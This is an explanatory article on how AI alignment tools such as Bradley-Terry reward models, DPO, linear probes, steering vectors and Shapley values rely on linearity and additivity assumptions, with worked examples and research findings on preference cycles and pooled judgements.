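# Linearity and additivity assumptions in AI alignment tools

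## What linearity and additivity mean, and where alignment tools use them

Linearity and additivity are properties of functions that let someone predict a whole from its parts. A function is additive when the joint effect of several parts equals the sum of their separate effects. It is linear when it is also proportional, so that doubling the input doubles the output. Several standard tools of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, assume linearity or additivity. Developers use some of them to train language models on human judgements. Researchers use others to detect what a model represents internally, change its behaviour, or estimate how much each cause contributed to an output.

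Assuming additivity reduces the number of measurements needed. Suppose an editor can make any combination of ten changes to an answer, which gives 1,024 possible versions. Without further assumptions, someone would have to score every one. If the effects of the changes add, they only need to score eleven versions, the original and one for each change made alone. The scores of the other 1,013 can be predicted from these, but the predictions are only as accurate as the assumption.

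### Definitions

A function f is additive if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all inputs x and y. It is linear if it also satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for every number c. For continuous functions of real numbers, additivity implies the other condition, so people tend to use "additive" for separate causes, which may just be present or absent, and "linear" for quantities that can grow or shrink.

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, such as f(x) = 3x + 5. It is not additive, because f(1) + f(1) is 16 but f(1 + 1) is 11. Equal steps in x still produce equal steps in the output, and many writers call affine functions linear because their graphs are straight lines.

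A function of several inputs is additively separable if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, as in f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). The terms don't have to be linear. For example, x² + y³ is separable even though doubling x quadruples the first term. The product xy is linear in each input when the other is held fixed, but it is not separable, because the effect of adding one to x depends on y.

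That dependence has a measure. For two changes a and b, the interaction is the part of their joint effect that the separate effects do not account for:

interaction = f(both) − f(a only) − f(b only) + f(neither)

The formula includes the last term because effects are differences from a starting point. With that term, the formula equals the effect of both changes together, minus the effect of a alone, minus the effect of b alone. Any constant cancels, so the interaction is zero for an affine function. It is also zero for a separable function if a and b change different inputs.

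Suppose a judge gives a draft answer 10 points. Adding only a worked example raises the score to 12, and so does adding only a list of exceptions. Adding both makes the answer long and confusing, and the score drops to 7.

| | No list of exceptions | List of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 10 | 12 |
| Worked example | 12 | 7 |

The interaction is 7 − 12 − 12 + 10 = −7. Someone who tested each addition alone and assumed additivity would have predicted 14 points. Both tests were accurate, so repeating them would not have revealed the error.

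Whether effects add also depends on the scale used to measure them, so a claim of additivity is incomplete unless it specifies the scale. Suppose each of two changes on its own raises the chance that a judge approves an answer from 50% to 90%. The effects cannot add on the probability scale, because the sum would be 130%, but they can add on the log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of p/(1 − p) in place of the probability p. Each change multiplies the odds by 9, so both together would multiply them by 81, which gives a chance of approval of about 98.8%.

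### Language models and activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. This sum is exact, but each term depends on all the tokens before it.

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token. Researchers call this list an activation and treat it as a vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives its length as 768 for the smallest GPT-2 model, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

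Transformers combine the outputs of their layers by addition. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector that first represents it) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each block of the network adds two outputs to the stream, one from an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and one from a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's vector separately. GPT-3 has 96 blocks, so the final vector for a token is a sum of 193 vectors.

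Elhage and colleagues conclude that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". A later note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, disputes how much follows from that. The stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, but each output is a non-linear function of what came before. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream halfway up, every later layer receives a different input and produces a different output. The final vector changes by v plus the changes in those later outputs, and no simple formula gives their size.

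A simple example with a single number in place of a vector shows the effect. The stream starts at 0, and the next layer adds any amount by which the stream exceeds 3. Adding 2 to the stream gives a final value of 2. Adding another 2 brings the stream to 4, so the layer adds 1 and the final value is 5. This value is the exact sum of its contributions (2 + 2 + 1), but the two additions have an interaction of 1, because together they raise the final value by 5, while each alone raises it by 2.

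Part of the disagreement concerns normalisation, the step that rescales the stream before a layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues set it aside, reasoning that it can be merged into neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. The note counts that rescaling among the main sources of non-linearity, together with the multilayer perceptrons. It also points out that a network without residual connections would count as linear in the same weak sense. This objection seems right about the architecture, but experiments are needed to determine whether added vectors have predictable effects in practice. The note does accept as useful that the log-probabilities of the next token are linear in the last layer's vector, apart from a normalising term.

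### Reward models and the RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. Usually, developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of responses, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that outputs a number predicting how good people would judge a response to be. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

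*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a reward model is usually a language model with a small linear head added, which turns the final activation, often the one at the end-of-text token, into a single number. Liu and colleagues write this as r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y the response, φ the activation and η a list of learned weights. The reward is linear in the activation but not in the text, because the network computes the activation from the text nonlinearly. A reward model can therefore, in principle, learn the interaction of −7 in the table above if its training data contain such cases.

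Training then seeks the model π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty. As Lambert explains, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one lets it move further to increase reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

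This objective has an exact solution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives it by taking one prompt at a time and requiring that the probabilities sum to one. At the maximum, the quantity r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) must be the same for every response, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one response to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

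where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, one with a starting probability of 90% and a reward of 0, and the other with a starting probability of 10% and a reward of 2. The second response's probability rises to about 86% with β = 0.5, about 45% with β = 1, and about 12% with β = 10. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

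Developers cannot list every response a large model might give, so they approximate the solution by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model in small steps. The formula describes the target, which a trained model may not reach. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the target as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior belief and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that the same formula covers newer training in which an automatic check, such as a test of a mathematical answer, supplies the reward.

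On the log scale, the solution is the sum log π₀ + r/β − log Z. Adding two rewards multiplies their effects on probability, so a wrong assumption of additivity can change the odds by a large factor. In the draft-answer example, a reward model that learned the value of each addition alone and added them would score the version with both additions 4 points above the original, when it should be 3 points below. With β = 1, training would aim to multiply the starting odds of that version against the original by about 55, but with the true scores the factor would be about 0.05. The 7-point error in the reward therefore changes the target odds by a factor of roughly 1,100.

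### Five tools and what they add

- A Bradley-Terry reward model rests on the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores. It adds up preference gaps: the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C.
- A weighted sum of rewards turns several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, into one number by multiplying each score by a fixed weight and adding the products. A loss on one objective can then always be made good by a large enough gain on another, at the same rate everywhere.
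- A linear probe is a classifier that detects a property, for instance whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of the entries of an activation. Its users commonly appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store concepts as directions in activation space.
- A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change one trait of its behaviour. The addition takes place inside the network, and the hope is that it shifts the trait in much the same way whatever else the activation contains.
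- A Shapley value gives each part of an input or system a share of the output, equal to the part's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the parts could be added. The shares add up to the difference between the output with all parts present and the output with none.

### Three kinds of assumption

An assumption is exact by construction when it follows from the design of a system or the definition of a quantity. The residual stream is a sum of layer outputs because engineers designed transformers that way, and Shapley shares add up to the total because the formula guarantees it. Such statements don't need experimental confirmation because no experiment could overturn them.

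Other assumptions are approximate claims about how people or models behave. Two examples are that people's preference gaps add along a chain of comparisons and that a steering vector has a similar effect on different prompts. Researchers can measure how far off each assumption is, and the error may differ between models or between groups of judges.

An axiom is a condition that the designers of a method impose on it because they find it reasonable. The additivity axiom behind the Shapley value requires that if an output is the sum of two quantities, a part's share of the output equals the sum of its shares of the two. Data cannot refute an axiom, but critics can argue that it is the wrong one for a given purpose, or show that people who rely on the resulting numbers draw false conclusions.

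A single tool often contains more than one of these, and it is easy to treat them all as equally certain. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream is exact arithmetic, but its effect on behaviour is an empirical question. For this reason, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* urges researchers to stop citing the architecture in support of such methods and to rely on experimental results alone. The same note conjectures that residual connections may make additive functions easier for a network to learn, which would explain why steering works as often as it does. A linear probe also computes an exact weighted sum, but whether that sum tracks the property in question on new data has to be tested. For each of the five tools, the following sections describe the assumption, the conclusions that depend on it, and what happened when it failed.

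## Bradley-Terry reward models: preferences as differences of one score

A reward model outputs one number per response, but the people who supply its training data usually only say which of two responses they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons, and analysts have used it to rate sports teams from match results. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

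P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Solving for the score difference gives log(P/(1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B). The log-odds are additively separable, so an improvement to A raises them by the same amount whatever B is.

### Derivation and training loss

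The formula follows from assuming that a person picks each option with probability proportional to its value u. With two options, P(A over B) = u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)). Writing u as e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^(r(A)) produces the sigmoid.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a second derivation, which makes the assumptions about annotators explicit. It assumes that each response has one true score, and that an annotator perceives that score plus a personal error and picks the response whose perceived score is higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with the same spread for every response, the annotator picks A over B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). If the errors are normally distributed, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which replaces the sigmoid with a very similar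 curve.

Bradley-Terry assumes that the errors have the same distribution for every response. Without this assumption, preferences can run in a circle even if judges rate each response on its own. Suppose A receives ratings of 2, 4 and 9 equally often, B receives 1, 6 and 8, and C receives 3, 5 and 7. Then A outscores B, B outscores C, and C outscores A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and learns a separate distribution of ratings for each response, with Bradley-Terry as the special case where the distribution is a Gumbel curve of fixed shape.

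To train a reward model, developers minimise the average of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over the labelled pairs, which is the same as maximising the probability of the labels. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer. Pairs that it already ranks with confidence have little influence.

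### Log-odds along a chain

Suppose 80% of judges prefer A to B, and 80% prefer B to C. The odds are 4 to 1 in both cases. Log-odds add along the chain, so the odds multiply, and A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94.1%. Thurstone's model would give 95.4%. Real judges might do something else:

| Share preferring A to C | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 94.1% | Log-odds add exactly |
| Any other share of 80% or more | The order is consistent, but the log-odds do not add |
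| Between 50% and 80% | The order is consistent, but no single score with identical, independent errors fits |
| Below 50% | The preferences form a cycle |

The 80% boundary comes from strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Every model with one score per response and identical, independent errors satisfies this condition.

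Ordinary preference data rarely show which row applies. Sun and colleagues point out that annotators typically compare each response only once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. If no response appears in two comparisons, the data contain no chains. The reward model then infers the missing comparisons by giving similar scores to responses with similar activations, and the 94.1% is an untested prediction. Checking is much easier for a public arena that ranks chatbots, which has over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models.

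### The missing zero point

Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between the scores unchanged, so the predicted preferences and the loss stay the same. Since annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, the data determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. A response that scores 3 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* objects that such scores offer no trusted threshold for accepting a response.

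The constant is harmless in RLHF because it multiplies the target weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which the normalising term Z(x) cancels. Comparing responses to different prompts would reduce the unknown constants from one per prompt to a single constant shared by all prompts. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons with simulated annotators and obtained better reward models, mainly because two responses to the same prompt were often too similar for a label to be informative.

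### How direct preference optimization inherits the assumption

The formula for the target of RLHF, π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), also works in reverse. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the steps. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards. Rafailov and colleagues substituted that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

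loss = −log σ(β·log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each response still has a score, equal to β times the log of the factor by which training has made that response more likely. According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO removes only one of the two approximations in standard RLHF. It no longer needs a reward model that generalises to new responses, but it still converts pairwise preferences into one score per response.

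The assumption now affects the language model's probabilities. With β = 0.1, an 80% preference for A over B sets a target of multiplying the starting odds of A against B by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Along the chain above, the factor for A over C is about a trillion, even if nobody has compared A with C. If every label favours A, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, however large the gap already is. Identity Preference Optimization, a variant that Azar and colleagues designed for this problem, penalises the squared distance of the gap from a fixed target.

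### What needs the gaps and what needs only the order

Some uses of a reward model depend on the size of the differences between scores, and others only on which score is higher.

| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Which of N sampled responses is best? | Correct order |
| How far should training shift probability towards a response? | Correct gaps |
| Which of two models has the higher average reward? | Correct gaps |
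| Is the preference for A over B stronger than that for C over D? | Correct gaps |
| Is this response good enough to show a user? | Correct gaps and a zero point |

Suppose three responses have equal starting probabilities and true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the probabilities that maximize the RLHF objective are 9%, 24% and 67%. A reward model that output the cubes of these rewards, 0, 1 and 8, would rank the responses correctly, but it would raise the optimal probability of the best response to 99.9%. Cubing the rewards would also distort averages. A language model that always gives the middle response and one that alternates between the best and the worst both have an average true reward of 1. With the cubes, the first model's average would still be 1, but the second's would be 4.

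Sun and colleagues defend Bradley-Terry by arguing that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They call a model order consistent if it ranks every pair of responses as the true scores do, so its output is an increasing function of the true score. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it keeps the same response under any such function. On this view, Bradley-Terry is one convenient way to learn an order, and it doesn't matter much whether the log-odds of human preferences really add.

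Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more often right the further apart two true scores are. Under this assumption, they prove that a model which nearly always agrees with the annotators' labels also agrees with the true order on most pairs. The proof requires agreement above 85%, which a model can't reach if annotators get more than 15% of pairs wrong. In their own experiments, they treat error rates from 5% to 38% as realistic.

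If only the order matters, an ordinary classifier should also work. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from a response alone, whether it had won or lost its comparison, and used the output as a reward. Over more than 12,000 runs with six language models, these classifiers were generally better than Bradley-Terry models at picking the best of 500 responses, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is good evidence that best-of-N sampling doesn't need the exact Bradley-Terry formula. The experiments can't show that an order always exists, because existing reward models supplied the preference labels, and preferences derived from a single score can't form a cycle.

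Reward gaps between responses matter more when developers train a language model than when they choose among its responses. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models. The model trained with plain DPO ranked 71% of test pairs correctly, but its reward gaps had a correlation of only 0.29 with the dataset's score differences.

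They then added labels stating which of two preferences was stronger, and trained the model to put a larger gap on the stronger one. In one version, every preference in the data appeared equally often as the stronger of the two. This model ranked 80% of test pairs correctly, and its answers beat those of plain DPO 57.8% of the time. In another version, they paired preferences at random, so strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger of the two. That model ranked only 71% of test pairs correctly, but its answers beat those of plain DPO 62.4% of the time. The first version had gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost it on strong ones.

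The judge in this experiment was a reward model trained on the same dataset, so the exact win rates deserve some caution. Results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, showed the same trend. This doesn't contradict the theory of order consistency, since a perfect order would have no weak or strong mistakes. But real reward models make mistakes, and how much a mistake matters depends on the gap.

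Large score differences are also hard to learn. Raising a predicted preference from 50% to 51% requires increasing the score difference by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% requires an increase of 0.70. Small errors in probability therefore become large errors in reward when one response is clearly better, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

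### Cycles

Order consistency still requires preferences that fit a single ranking, and cyclic preferences don't. Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds around any loop must sum to zero, because (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0. Here each of the three log-odds is log(7/3), or about 0.85, and they sum to 2.54, so no set of scores can reproduce these preferences.

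The best fit gives all three responses the same score. The loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins matches the observed number. If annotators compare each pair 100 times, A wins 70 times against B and 30 times against C, which makes 100 wins in 200 comparisons. B and C also win 100 each, and equal scores predict 100 wins for every response. The fitted model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although annotators prefer one response 70% of the time in each. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as for coin flips, while the true probabilities would give 0.61.

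Equal scores are a fairly benign outcome, because training would leave the odds among the three responses unchanged. Uneven data produce worse errors and make the ranking depend on which pairs annotators happen to be shown. If annotators compare A and B twice as often as the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last, and predicts that 54% will prefer A to C when the true share is 30%. If they never compare A with C, the prediction comes entirely from the other two pairs and rises to 84.5%.

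A single judge can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Suppose the judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on tone. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. Raheja and Pochhi likewise say that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Pooled votes can also form a cycle when judges disagree, even if each judge ranks the answers consistently.

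### Evidence of cycles

Most measurements of intransitivity test language models, which now supply many of the labels in preference datasets. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) has a model judge every pair in random subsets of items and measures the share of subsets without cycles, which typically falls as the subsets grow. Models also tend to favour an answer because it comes first or second, which could create false cycles, so *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varies the order of the answers when testing Llama 3 judges for intransitivity.

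Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran the most thorough test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between every pair of 50 items on four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit. They then measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with the violations that chance would produce under any single score with identical errors. The violations were significantly larger for every model and task, even with the prompt wording and the order of presentation held fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

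Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent orders, and found that such a mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single order. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of about five orders and Gemma 4 31B needed one. Gemma 3 12B needed only one on three of the four tasks, although the test for violations had rejected a single score on those three as well. With so many repeated comparisons, a deviation can be statistically significant but too small to matter for prediction.

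A cycle does not always mean that the items lack a true order. In the factual tasks, for example, cities have a true order by population, so if a model's answers form a cycle, at least one of them is wrong, and it is correct to average the cycle away. Jokes and moral dilemmas may have no true order to recover.

Psychologists have studied intransitive human choices since at least Tversky's work in 1969, but evidence of them is harder to get from the datasets used to train reward models. A dataset that compares each response only once cannot show a cycle, however common cycles are among its annotators.

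### Models that allow cycles

Munos and colleagues introduced an alternative that does not use scores, called Nash learning from human feedback. It treats training as a game between two language models, which a model wins by producing the response that judges prefer. The goal is a model that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other.

The difference shows when a cycle is lopsided. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry ranks A first because it has the most wins overall, so best-of-N sampling would always choose A, even though 70% prefer C to it. The solution of the game is to give C half of the time and A and B a quarter each, a mixture that no response beats more than half the time. But finding this mixture requires a preference for every pair of responses, and a model that reads two responses together has to run about K²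 times to compare K of them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid that cost. In their general preference model, each response has a vector in place of a score. In the simplest version A has the vector (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds of preferring A to B are

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the formula's sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities sum to one. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is Bradley-Terry. In general, the formula equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. Three vectors of length 0.99, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 70% cycle. Vectors with more entries add up several such terms, and with enough of them the model can represent any table of pairwise log-odds. The model computes one vector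 per response, so the amount of computation grows with K, as it does for Bradley-Terry.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a weakness in this design. For three vectors in a plane to form a cycle, they must surround the origin. A fourth response can beat all three only if they lie within half a turn of it, which is then impossible. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number there are cycles that leave no room for a clear winner. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score to the vector term:

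log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + (vector term)

The split uses a theorem that any table of pairwise log-odds is the sum of a transitive part, made up of differences between scores, and a cyclic part, which averages to zero for every response. A response's score is its average log-odds against all responses, including itself. In the lopsided cycle, the scores are 0.45 for A, −0.45 for B and 0 for C.

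| Comparison | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.45 | 1.30 |
| C over A | 0.85 | −0.45 | 1.30 |

No set of separate scores can account for the cyclic part, so it plays the same role here as an interaction does for two changes to a draft. In the trained model, the vector term meant to capture cycles also captures some of the ordinary ranking. It would be purely cyclic only if the vectors averaged to zero, but Huang and colleagues measured an average of (0.13, −0.51) for vectors of length one.

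### How much of the gain is due to cycles

These models learn cycles when the data contain them. Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback by judging each pair on a different criterion, so that every set of three responses formed a cycle. The general preference model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry. A strict ranking can satisfy only two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so no model that gives each response a single score could have exceeded 67% accuracy.

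The general preference model's advantage over Bradley-Terry is smaller on natural data, and its cause is less clear. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. Using Gemma 2B as the base model, Zhang and colleagues reported 74.9% for Bradley-Terry and up to 82.3% for the general preference model. When Huang and colleagues retrained both, the general preference model scored about 81%, close to Zhang and colleagues' result for vectors of the same size. But Bradley-Terry reached 79.8%, so most of the original gain came from a weak baseline.

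Huang and colleagues also tested the hybrid on RewardBench 2, in which a model has to pick the best of four responses.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model (best) | Hybrid (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The hybrid's gains over Bradley-Terry are 1.7 and 0.9 points, reported without error bars. Small changes to the hybrid's design, such as removing the limit on vector length, changed its average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Huang and colleagues stress its results on the Ties subset, where several answers are equally good. Scores on Ties differ in steps of 0.98 points, consistent with one item in 102, so the hybrid's lead over Bradley-Terry there is two items with the smaller base model and one with the larger.

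Neither benchmark contains preference cycles. Each item tests whether the model ranks a good response above worse ones, which a single score can express. A gain on these benchmarks must therefore come from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as the extra parameters or the way the vector term adapts to the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested language models trained on these preferences, which is closer to practice. The general preference model raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 but also made answers longer. After the third round of training, its length-corrected win rate was below Bradley-Terry's in all four comparisons. With the larger preference model and the same training method, for example, it was 39.5% against 42.6%.

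With the smaller preference model and the same training method, the hybrid reached a length-corrected win rate of 43.0%, against 40.1% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger model, both reached 40.6%. Huang and colleagues then changed the weights of the hybrid's two parts from round to round, which raised its win rate to 44.8% with the smaller model and 41.9% with the larger. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the full method scored 46.8% with the smaller model, against 40.9% for Bradley-Terry, and 44.7% with the larger, against 43.7%.

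The schedule behind these best results gives the transitive part double weight in the first round and switches the cyclic part off. By the third and last round, the cyclic part has reached only 42% of its normal weight. The reverse schedule, which starts with the cyclic part alone, lowered the win rate with the larger preference model from 41.9% to 38.7%. This suggests that most of the model's performance comes from the ordinary score, even though the model was designed for cycles. A more direct test would be to have people compare every pair within small groups of responses, then check whether the hybrid's advantage is concentrated in the groups where their preferences form a loop.

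## One linear reward for many people or principles

Pooled preferences can produce a misleading Bradley-Terry ranking even when they contain no cycle. Developers usually fit one set of scores to comparisons from many people, without giving the reward model any information about who made each choice. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A > B > C, the other 40% rank them B > C > A, and the judges compare every pair equally often. The fitted model scores B highest, although 60% of the judges prefer A to both B and C.

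| Comparison | True share | Share predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but the best fit puts B first, with scores of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

The fitted scores rank the responses by total wins. A wins 0.6 of its comparisons with B and 0.6 of those with C, for a total of 1.2. B's total is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C's is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. The best fit again matches each response's predicted wins to its observed wins. A higher-scoring response has a better predicted chance against every opponent than a lower-scoring one, so it must also have more wins when all pairs are equally common.

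Ranking by total wins is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry fitting orders responses this way whenever each response can take any score, the data are unlimited, and the pairs are a uniform random sample.

The rule has some awkward properties. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so B leads only because the comparison includes a response that every judge considers worse than B. As with cycles, the order also depends on how often judges compare each pair, and A would come first if they compared A with B more than twice as often as the other pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If a little over a third of A's supporters falsely ranked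 B last, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

### Ranks in place of strengths

B may be the better compromise, since every judge ranks it first or second while 40% rank A last. That depends on how strongly people feel, which the comparisons don't measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's individual rankings. The pooled score therefore still reflects a sum over people, but the terms are ranks, so a strong preference counts no more than a mild one that spans the same number of places.

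*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a case where pooled comparisons favour the response with the lower average reward. Nine in ten users slightly prefer the second of two responses, with rewards of 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The tenth user finds the second response offensive, with rewards of 0.5 and −10. The average reward is 0.5 for the first response and −0.1 for the second. But if each group chooses according to Bradley-Terry with its own rewards, 56% of the pooled comparisons favour the second response, and training on them would make it more likely.

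Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled order matches the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. An offensive response breaks this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about other responses. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons alone, however many it receives. Even if a method could recover that order, following it might be undesirable, because people with the most extreme preferences can dominate an average, and the paper warns that catering to them could be dangerous.

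The same problem arises when one dataset combines several criteria. Half of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, compare responses on helpfulness and honesty, and the other half on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one.

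| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

As a remedy, they trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response, and judged responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution. The better of two versions preferred the harmful answer on 13.4% of the jailbreaks and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. When judged by its average score, the same model preferred the harmful answer on 32.1% of the jailbreaks, which was worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from the caution about disputed responses.

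### The linear social choice model

The Borda result assumes that every response can have any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a more restricted setting, which it calls linear social choice. Each response has a fixed feature vector x, and its reward is the weighted sum θ·x. Each judge has a personal list of weights and ranks the responses by the resulting sums. The task is to find one θ for everyone. This corresponds to freezing a reward model's network and training only the final linear head.

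Ge and colleagues test methods of choosing θ against two axioms from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions:

- Pareto optimality: if every judge prefers one response to another, it must receive the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some θ can produce it, the fitted reward must produce that ranking.

If each response's score can be set independently and every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry satisfies the first axiom, because a response that everyone prefers to another always wins more comparisons. It still fails the second axiom. In the opening example, majorities support the order A, B, C, but the fitted scores give B, A, C.

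Ge and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, fitting with Bradley-Terry or almost any other convex loss can fail both axioms. In a small version of their construction, Bradley-Terry reverses a unanimous preference. Two thirds of the judges have the weights (1, 3) and one third have (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
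| E | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
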